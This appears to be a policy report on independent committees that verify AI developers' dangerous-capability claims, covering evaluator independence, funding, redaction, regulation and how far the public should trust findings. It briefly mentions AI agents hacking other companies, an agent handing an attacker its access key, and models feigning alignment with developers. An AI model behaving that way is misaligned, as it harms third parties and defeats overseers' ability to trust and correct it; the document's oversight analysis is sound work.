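In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents that good rules hadn't prevented. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud computer. The researcher had built the app with AI, and a flaw in it switched off the login check without warning. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, then used the key for three weeks to run about $600,000 worth of public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing.

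In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made a database of unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but someone had put sensitive transcripts in it by mistake. METR took the faulty service down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher found. METR believes that nobody read the sensitive transcripts and that the attackers tried the service only in passing.

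The May incident is more worrying for a committee, because a correct label doesn't protect a file once it is in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems. A committee can go further and keep hazardous transcripts off all networks. It should also ban the use of personal computers for committee work, since part-time members will otherwise use their own, as the researcher did in March.

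The committee should protect transcripts more carefully than any other data, because a weapons protocol in a transcript, unlike a release date, is still useful after the model is released. It therefore shouldn't copy METR's ranking, which sorts data into four categories and puts the outputs of unreleased models in the third, below training methods and release dates. That ranking makes sense when commercial secrets are the main worry.

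> Members read hazardous transcripts only in a room with no network connection. The committee publicly reports any loss or exposure of confidential material within 30 days.

An offline room slows the work and requires members to travel. A public report could also attract more attackers if the committee hasn't fixed the weakness, though 30 days should usually be long enough to fix it. METR took several months and made minor wording changes after showing its account to some of the companies it works with.

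### Lawsuits, and when secrecy ends

The developer is the party most likely to sue an AI committee, and it could claim that a critical finding revealed a trade secret. A member could spend years and a lot of money fighting even a weak case, and might soften the wording of a finding to avoid that risk. Complete immunity would go too far, because a member could then leak the transcripts without consequences.

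> The developer will not sue members over a finding published under this charter, and will pay for lawyers of their choice if someone else does, unless a court finds that they leaked confidential material deliberately or recklessly.

The charter should also set a date when secrecy ends, or at least when somebody has to justify it again. White called Anthropic's redactions "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", but didn't say when the company would next assess it. Automatic publication on a set date would be simpler and harder to evade. It would suit commercial secrets, but not a biological protocol or a participant's private conversation. A regular review would work for all three. The developer might give the same reason every time, but readers would at least be able to see that.

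> Every two years after the finding, the developer either publishes each passage it removed or gives the committee a current reason for keeping it secret. The committee publishes that reason.

The committee shouldn't keep the transcripts in the meantime, because a second copy would increase the risk of theft. The developer can store them while the committee keeps the hashes. The charter should also name a successor to receive the hashes in case the committee ceases to exist, as the one at ARC Evals did.

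### Three successes in 2,000

Suppose the committee regrades all 2,000 answers in the invented case and finds that the automatic grader had marked three correct answers as failures because of their format. The developer wants the number removed.

The members first have to decide whether the three answers are an urgent danger, since the model is already public. Two think one answer would save a trained person weeks of work. They tell the developer and the named official that afternoon, before anyone drafts the finding.

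In the closed session, the committee finds that the claim that the model failed every time is false, because it succeeded three times in 2,000 attempts. The developer had also registered a claim that it could rule out success rates above 0.2% with 95% confidence. That claim fails too, because with three successes it can rule out only rates above about 0.39%. The developer will point out that the observed rate, 0.15%, is still below 0.2%, but the registered claim was about the rates it could rule out. One member writes a dissent because they think the model's third answer is incomplete and shouldn't count as a success. The committee notes that the second claim would fail even with two successes, when the figure would be about 0.31%, so that nobody makes too much of the disagreement.

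The developer receives the draft and asks the committee to replace "three" with "a small number". It has a real argument, because an attacker could use the number to plan for about one success in 670 attempts. But the developer announced that the number was zero, so under the charter it can't remove the correction. It can ask the committee to leave out which question the model answered and what was unusual about the format, and the committee should agree to both.

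Other terms would have led to a different result.

| Terms | What the developer could do | What the public would read |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, as in the October 2026 review | Block the finding | Possibly nothing |
| METR's newer terms | Remove the number as non-public information | The records don't support the claim, and this conclusion depends on something the developer removed |
| The draft charter | Remove only the hazardous details | The model succeeded three times in 2,000 attempts, and the claim fails |

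METR's newer terms do fairly well here. A reader would learn that the announcement was wrong and could guess that the model had succeeded at least once. But the reader couldn't tell one success from 300, and a model that succeeds 15% of the time poses a very different danger from one that succeeds 0.15% of the time.

The developer then asks for another month to regrade the answers itself. The committee publishes on day 30 anyway and notes that the developer disputes the grading. In the redaction statement, the committee reports that the developer removed two passages because they were hazardous, that no conclusion depended on them, and that seeing them would make a reader slightly more worried.

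The next morning, the developer issues a press release headlined "Independent committee confirms model failed 99.85% of weapons tests". The arithmetic is right, but the committee asks for a correction, waits two business days and publishes one sentence: "We found that the developer's safety claim was not supported." The developer's lawyers write to the chair about trade secrets, but the developer has already promised not to sue over a finding published under the charter.

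These clauses don't make the developer withdraw the model, which would take legal powers that a charter can't create. Two years later, the developer has to explain why the two passages are still secret. It can publish the passage about the format if it has retired the grader and the answer's layout reveals nothing, but the passage that identifies the question will probably stay secret permanently.

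## Who is independent enough to serve, and who should pay?

Even a good charter depends on the people who apply it. In the case of the three successes, a member who hoped to work for the developer the following year might have judged all three answers incomplete.

### Four kinds of independence

A member is financially independent if the finding can't make them richer or poorer. The test is what the member, their household and their employer would gain or lose if the finding were bad instead of good. The chair of the Vioxx committee, who owned Merck stock, would have failed this test. Job offers, grants and consulting fees can matter as much as shares.

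Committee members are socially independent if they are free to embarrass the people under review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and says the same of the accountant's managers. A committee could show each candidate the names of everyone who ran the test or approved the model's release, and ask which of them the candidate has lived with, dated or worked with.

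Operational independence means that a member can do the work without the developer's goodwill. The test is to list everything the developer could withdraw at short notice, such as model access, free computing or a desk, and see whether losing it would stop the review or the member's ordinary job.

Intellectual independence is the hardest to test. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. That belief could make a reviewer too harsh, or too lenient with a developer whose leaders share it. Before opening any records, committee members could each write down what they expect to find and what would change their minds.

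A candidate can pass three of these tests and fail the fourth. For example, a professor with no shares, no friends in the industry and no fixed opinions may still need a developer to provide free model access for every experiment.

Written policies focus on money, probably because money leaves records, but they have gaps even there. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his mocking example, Andy leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their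 father's charity. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

A few more questions on the disclosure form would reveal most of this. But Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't stop developers from using future access as leverage, and disclosure won't solve that problem.

### Why the experts know the developers

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so many of the people who know how to get the best performance from them have worked at those companies or have friends who do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with developers for staff.

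On its *Careers* page, METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. This should make its staff less tempted by a developer's offer, although a developer can add shares to the base salary. These salaries also mean that the people METR hires are probably qualified for Anthropic to hire next.

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people best able to notice weak elicitation.

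### Whom Anthropic has chosen, and how evaluators earn their money

In its October announcement, Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, such as when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anyone who works inside the company, as METR's six staff do on Anthropic's own equipment, will find the operational condition hard to meet.

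Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more commercial. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

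Anthropic will pay Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion, so the firm could afford to lose the contract. Managers at Faculty might be more worried about losing it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to want them to think AI is safe. But its staff probably have fewer old friends at Anthropic than METR's staff do.

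METR accepts no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it can't accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than the rule in Barnes's undated post, which allowed donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. But METR uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

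Apollo Research takes the opposite view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair compensation. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, but refuses fees that depend on the outcome and miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates. This approach has some merit, because an invoice is easy to understand, whereas free tokens and goodwill are hard to value.

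Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, discloses its funding in unusual detail. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. If those holdings are mostly shares in the donors' employers, a finding that lowered Anthropic's value would also leave its employees with less to give. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and counts interests held through a spouse or dependent.

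| Evaluator | Do developers pay for its evaluations? | Other support from developers or their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No | Free tokens and model access |
| Apollo Research | Generally, at market rates | No miscellaneous grants or investments from those it evaluates |
| Transluce | Allowed, but none so far | 38% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees |
| Accenture | Yes, Anthropic does | Anthropic is investing in the same field |

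An evaluator that refuses payment may still lack control over the published text. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final version. The summary appeared in November, four days after the assessment that Anthropic could redact but not rewrite.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

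In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR's employees, in Gyges's view, would mostly spend time with their friends or their boss's friends.

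Gyges next objects to METR's size. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.

Gyges objects to METR's free tokens because tokens are the main product that AI companies sell, which makes them a valuable gift even if METR would never resell them. Gyges also traces money through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Under an earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but points to $10 million that METR recently received from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme, and Gyges suspects that everyone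 expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is unproven.

Gyges treats revocable access as the least serious objection, because it applies to any voluntary scheme. Anthropic can end METR's access if METR doesn't "play nice".

The RAND connection looks like the weakest part of this case. Even if the suspicion is right, $10 million is small beside the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably survive losing one such funder. The point about size is correct for a company-wide inspection but matters less for a single test. METR lists 25 technical staff, and a committee of five could regrade the invented developer's 2,000 answers within a month.

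METR's published work is the best reply to the charge of friendship. Since Gyges wrote, METR has called one of Anthropic's safety arguments far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and has said publicly that Anthropic understated how fast its research was accelerating. A reviewer who cared only about staying friends would be very unlikely to publish either finding. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has also given up its veto over the METR team in its offices.

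Still, these findings show only that METR will criticise Anthropic, and a stranger might have criticised it more. Friendship can affect which questions a reviewer asks, how long they press for an answer, and whether they put a bad fact in the summary or in an appendix. Readers would not see any of this in a published report, however critical. The findings also don't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access, since there is no sign that Anthropic has made such a threat.

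A direct test of whether social ties affect METR's reviews would be to give the same confidential file to METR and to an equally skilled team with no friends at Anthropic, have each write its report independently, and compare the two. If they reached similar conclusions over several reviews, the social ties would matter much less, but the second team would be hard to find.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, has the more basic worry that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She wants developers to publish the evidence so that nobody has to rely on opaque judgement. NPR's report by Huo (2026), *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also raises questions about the field's science and independence. These problems are connected, because a friend of the developer can skew an opinion about whether a model is safe much more easily than a count of server logs. A committee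 should therefore apply its strictest conflict-of-interest rules to members who judge the safety conclusion.

### Who should pay?

In financial auditing, the company under audit usually pays the auditor. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress kept this arrangement in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 but required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The act also created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

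The best-known experiment on who pays auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these rules for two years for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

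Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They falsely reported compliance far less often under the new rules, and the plants then polluted less.

This is good evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt an audit, and that changing it can help. But the researchers changed appointment, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. Technicians can also check a chimney reading by measuring again. A separate panel could similarly check a committee's count of successes by regrading a sample from, say, one review in ten, but it couldn't check the committee's view of the safety conclusion this way.

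| Source of money | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Quick, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | Members want the next contract |
| A pooled industry fund | No single developer controls a member's income | Developers all benefit from reassuring findings, and may want harsh ones for a rival |
| A regulator | Members don't need any developer's business | Political pressure, especially if the government also wants to use the model |
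| A foundation | No fees from the industry | Donors may own shares in developers or hold strong views about AI |

There is enough money to fund these reviews. If five members each work 15 days at $2,000 a day, a review costs $150,000 in fees, and the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would pay for more than 1,300 of them. The committee can also insist on paying for its tokens instead of accepting them for free. If a typical transcript has 5,000 tokens, rerunning 100 attempts at ten times the original budget would take about 5 million tokens, which would cost $250 at $50 per million.

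The pooled fund seems the best of the four for a committee that reviews several developers. Six companies paying $500,000 a year each could support 20 reviews. They should commit the money several years ahead, or a company could respond to a bad finding by leaving. Developers should have no say in how the fund spends their contributions, because otherwise the pool only hides who is paying whom. Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism of AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

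A foundation could pay for the first few reviews, since persuading six rivals to share the cost may take years. It should publish its donors' stakes in AI companies. METR already gets funding from several sources, including foundations, the UK government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. If one of them withdrew its money over a finding, METR would still have the others.

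### Choosing members and keeping them in place

Whoever pays, the developer shouldn't choose the members. An outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, could keep a list of qualified people and draw a committee from it at random. The developer could object to a member for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor, but couldn't pick the replacement.

A lottery alone doesn't ensure an independent committee. If 10 of the 30 people on the list have close friends at the developer, a random draw of five has about a 19% chance of giving those ten a majority. The appointing body should fill each seat separately and allow at most one member with a close tie, which the finding should disclose.

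Members should have the expertise that the committee's work requires. In the invented case, a biologist would lead the grading, a statistician would draw the samples, and a forensic accountant would compare the run log with the billing records. None of them needs to have worked in AI. The other two members would be elicitation specialists, one of whom could have the one permitted tie if the appointing body couldn't otherwise fill the seat. If there were only one specialist, the other members would have to accept whatever that person told them about prompts and tools. For a manipulation test, a psychologist could replace the biologist.

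It would also help if the two specialists disagreed about how dangerous AI is. They would probably argue more and slow the committee down, but a finding they both signed would be harder to dismiss as the product of one movement or one industry.

Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods before people move from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. Sarbanes–Oxley offers a precedent for a one-year period. It bars an audit firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

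A long waiting period between leaving a developer and joining a committee would keep out people with bad conflicts of interest, but it would also keep out people with current knowledge, since someone who left three years ago may never have used today's tools. One year seems reasonable, along with a permanent ban on reviewing one's own work.

The ban after service is more expensive for the member. If a developer would pay a specialist $1 million a year and the specialist's next-best job pays $300,000, a one-year ban costs the specialist $700,000, more than 20 times the $30,000 fee for the review. Few people would accept that, so the ban should cover only the developer under review and leave the member free to join another. But a member who hopes to join a competitor has a reason to be harsh, so the charter should also forbid job talks with any developer during the review and require members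 to report every approach.

Members should serve a single fixed term, perhaps three years, because someone who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anybody. The terms should end in different years so that the committee doesn't lose too much experience at once. Sarbanes–Oxley takes a milder approach, requiring an audit's lead partner to step aside after five years but allowing the firm to stay.

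Only the appointing body should be able to remove a member before the term ends, and only for reasons listed in the charter, such as leaking a transcript or hiding a conflict of interest. It should publish the reason. The fund should set aside the full fee before the review starts, so that nobody can delay payment while the members decide what to write. If the developer bars a member from its reading room, the committee should report this as a refusal of access, and the member should keep the fee and the vote.

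## Who can make a developer submit, publish and act?

Even well-chosen and properly paid members can do very little if the developer stops sending them records. A committee needs the power to obtain records and publish its findings, and a bad finding needs to have consequences, such as a delayed release or a fine.

Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the committee loses access to the records when the developer ends the arrangement. It can keep the right to publish if the contract says so, but it can never require anyone to act on its findings. METR is in roughly this position at Anthropic, which can no longer veto METR's conclusions but can still end its access. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

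Governments can fill some of these gaps, and the European Union has gone furthest.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer, and it has all these powers whether or not the developer has a committee.

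The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. A public call for evaluators open for 20 business days counts as a reasonable search. A developer that offers unattractive terms might therefore get no applicants and release the model anyway, although it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

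A committee's finding probably wouldn't satisfy this requirement on its own. The Code calls for outsiders to conduct evaluations, and a committee mostly checks one the developer has already done. The committee's reruns are a kind of test, but 100 attempts at ten times the budget fall well short of the thorough evaluation the Code describes. The developer would still need an outside evaluator, or a committee with enough time and access to do both jobs.

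The Commission's AI Office could see at least some of the transcripts. A developer that follows the Code gives the office a full report on the model by the time the model goes on sale, redacted only where national security law requires. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If three of the invented developer's 2,000 transcripts contain successes, five random samples have less than a 1% chance of including one. The office can ask for more samples, and the Act lets the Commission request any further information it needs to check compliance, so it could demand all 2,000 transcripts if it had a reason to look.

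A committee could supply that reason. Under the Code, a developer must update its report when new developments suggest that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A public finding that the model succeeded three times would almost certainly qualify.

Developers attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract might keep a critical report out of the developer's submission. The developer still has to explain its choice of evaluator, from which the AI Office can learn whom to ask. A committee's contract should state that no duty of secrecy prevents disclosure to a regulator with a legal right to the information.

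The Commission is much weaker at informing the public. Developers that follow the Code publish only a summary of their report, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details. The Commission must also protect trade secrets. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and these could include members of a verification committee, but they would then work under its secrecy rules. A separate committee with a right to publish could give the public information that the Commission doesn't.

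It isn't yet clear how willing the Commission is to use its new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the hacking happened. If they are right, the Commission may have little say over tests of models that aren't yet on sale. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

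### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require outside evaluation. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could mention a committee's finding there, but one that used no evaluators could say so and still comply.

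The state has no routine access to transcripts. Developers send it reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general might obtain transcripts in an investigation, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

SB 53 could still give a committee's finding legal weight, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The invented developer could rely on that exception for its first announcement of 2,000 failures, since it had trusted a faulty grader. It would have much more trouble doing so if it repeated the claim after a committee had shown it three successes.

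The law also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the text that METR quotes in its comparison of safety policies. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until a committee has published its finding, releasing the model earlier would break the law. The developer can change its framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

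California's penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual sales up to $300 million. A company that expects to earn millions of dollars a day from a new model might pay California's fine rather than comply, although it would also have to defend itself in public against the attorney general.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version she and legislators agreed on largely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require outside evaluation either, so a committee's finding would again be optional, and the state would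 normally see a developer's reports but not its transcripts.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

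- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

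A verification committee could provide part of the third layer. Its finding would show whether the developer had measured one dangerous ability properly, but the accord calls for a check on whether the company's controls work in general. The committee in the fourth layer is made up of company directors. Unlike outsiders, a board can delay a release, but directors also have to look after the company's interests. As Mascellino describes the accord, the directors receive the evaluator's reports, but nobody is required to publish them or show a regulator the transcripts.

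No law enforces the accord, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive calls it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a signatory dismissed its outside evaluator, the other companies and the White House could complain, but nobody could fine it.

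A public promise can still change what companies do. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access in October, but the accord probably wasn't the main reason for that access. Anthropic had already committed to embedding evaluators, and it had announced its partnership with Accenture 11 days before the signing. A better test would be whether a signatory that had made no such plans appoints an evaluator and gives it real access.

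Congress could make the pledge compulsory but hasn't done so. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws, so a committee could have lost the help it gets from SB 53. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Belmore (2026) then reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

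In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups called for mandatory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### A government test with secret criteria

The US government has a separate framework for reviewing advanced models before release. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to complete it by 1 August. They met the deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework. Reviews are voluntary, and any company the White House hasn't briefed might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the details.

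Axios reported on 4 August that the framework would stay secret. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public wouldn't know which companies it covered, who the evaluators were, what criteria they used or why they reached their conclusions. In Cato's view, the purpose of an evaluation is to have someone other than the developer tell the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism when the government approves or rejects a model.

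Cato accepts keeping some details classified because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But it argues that the government could still publish its general criteria and its definition of a covered model. This seems right, because the companies under review presumably learn the criteria and can prepare for the test anyway, so keeping them secret mainly prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good.

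A secret test could find a dangerous flaw that the developer then fixes, which would protect people even if they never heard about it. So Cato goes too far when it says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But a secret test can't give the public a reason to believe that a model is safe.

Nobody outside the process can tell whether a verification committee's finding would count under this framework, or whether officials ask for a developer's own transcripts. A committee could still send officials its finding, and they already have some means of acting on it. Cato mentions that the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after deeming them unsafe for release. But the government chooses when to use that power, and a developer cannot know in advance which finding would trigger it.

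### Contracts, insurers, customers and promises

A committee could also get some leverage without any help from a government.

| Source of pressure | What it could secure | If the developer ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the committee | Access for one review and a lasting right to publish | The committee publishes what it has found and may keep a deposit |
| Insurer | A review before each policy begins or renews | Cover ends or becomes more expensive |
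| Large customer | A finding before the customer uses a new model | The customer can cancel, if it has an alternative |
| Public promise not to release without a finding | A delay until the committee has finished | The developer withdraws the promise and takes the criticism |

A contract is the easiest of these to arrange. But if the developer breaks it, the committee would struggle to win much in court, because it hasn't lost much money. The developer could instead place a deposit with a third party, which it would forfeit if it left before the review ended. The deposit would have to be large to matter. If a month's delay would cost the developer $100 million in sales, it would rather forfeit $5 million. But if the deposit is very large, courts can regard it as a penalty and refuse to enforce the forfeit.

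Insurers have made private inspection close to compulsory in other industries. Marine insurers generally expect an independent classification society to have inspected a large ship, and under widely used policy terms, cover ends automatically if the ship loses its classification. An insurer of AI developers could similarly make cover depend on a committee's finding.

The comparison with shipping is weaker for weapons risks. A shipowner's insurer pays for much of the damage when a ship sinks, so it wants a careful inspection. If an AI model helped someone cause $50 billion of harm, an insurer that had sold a $500 million policy would pay for at most 1% of the harm, and might pay nothing if the victims couldn't prove the model's role. The insurer would therefore have less reason than the public to insist on a demanding review. A rich developer could also go without insurance.

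Large customers have a similar problem. A bank that uses a model to write software cares whether the model leaks the bank's data, but loses nothing directly if the model also helps a stranger make a weapon. The bank may prefer a better model with no finding to a worse one with a good finding. A government department has more reason to care about public safety, and could require a finding in every contract it signs. This would work best if several departments did it together, because a developer could manage without one department's contract.

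The public promise is the only one of the four that directly concerns the release. By December 2025, nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared included conditions for halting a model's deployment, so adding a committee's finding to those conditions wouldn't be a large change. But all twelve provided for updating the policy, so a developer under pressure from a competitor could drop the condition a week before launch. Doing so quietly would be harder if the promise were part of the framework that California requires.

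Suppose the invented developer has put the promise in its California framework and ends the arrangement on day 20, just after the committee finds the three successes. The committee can't read any more transcripts, but its contract lets it publish the finding and the fact that the developer left. If the developer sells the model in the EU, the Commission can demand all 2,000 transcripts and could use the committee's hashes to check whether anyone had altered the log. In California, the developer can no longer claim in good faith that its model failed every time.

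If the developer leaves on day 2 instead, before anyone regrades an answer, the committee can report only that the developer registered a test and then withdrew from the review. Regulators would still have the same powers, but they would have no evidence that this test needed more attention than any other.

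## How much should the public believe a committee's finding?

If the developer stays until the end of the review, the committee publishes its finding, and readers have to decide how much to believe it without seeing any transcripts. How much they should believe it depends mostly on how often the committee would confirm a false claim.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the developer's claim is true, and the committee confirms 90% of true claims. (It rejects the rest by mistake or can't finish checking them.) Out of 100 such claims, 80 are true, and the committee confirms 72 of those. If it also confirms 5% of the 20 false claims, that adds one. Then 72 of the 73 confirmed claims are true, so a confirmation should raise the reader's belief to about 99%. If the committee confirms 30% of false claims, that adds six instead, and belief should rise to 92%. At 60%, it adds twelve, and belief should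 rise to only 86%.

| False claims the committee confirms | Belief after a confirmation, starting from 80% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 95% |
| 30% | 92% | 75% |
| 60% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the committee confirms true and false claims equally often, so a confirmation should not change what the public believes. The value of a confirmation depends mostly on how often the committee refuses to confirm false claims, and confirming more of the true ones adds little. If the committee confirmed every true claim but still confirmed 30% of the false ones, a confirmation would raise belief from 80% to 93% instead of 92%.

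A committee may confirm a false claim because its members miss the problem or are reluctant to report it. If ten successes are hidden among the 2,000 transcripts, members who regrade a random 300 will miss all ten about a fifth of the time, however willing they are to report them. Bak-Coleman worries more about reluctance, since an evaluator who hopes for a job or another invitation has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that doesn't depend on the result won't remove this incentive.

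An outside body could measure how often the committee misses problems by sending it practice files with a planted error, such as a log with deleted runs. If the committee caught the error in 20 files out of 20, it probably misses fewer than 14% of such errors. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. But these drills would be a poor test of the members' courage, because no real developer would be angry about the result.

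A committee's record is better evidence of its willingness to reject false claims, but it takes time to build. If 80% of claims are true and committees confirm 90% of those, a strict committee that also confirms 5% of false claims has about a 4% chance of confirming ten claims in a row. A lax one that confirms 60% of false claims has about a 17% chance. Ten straight confirmations should make readers more suspicious that the committee is lax, unless developers have been fixing problems before publication, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be common. A committee can dispel this suspicion by publishing its findings from before the fixes.

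It is also easier for a committee to refuse to confirm part of a claim than all of it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. If the only choices had been "confirmed" and "not confirmed", METR might have found "not confirmed" much harder to publish.

### What a missing finding means

Suppose the developer can block any finding except a confirmation. If the committee announces each review when it begins, readers will notice when no finding follows. If the committee confirms 30% of false claims, 22 of the same 100 claims will get no published finding, of which 8 are true and 14 are false. When no finding appears, readers should lower their belief that the claim is true from 80% to about 36%.

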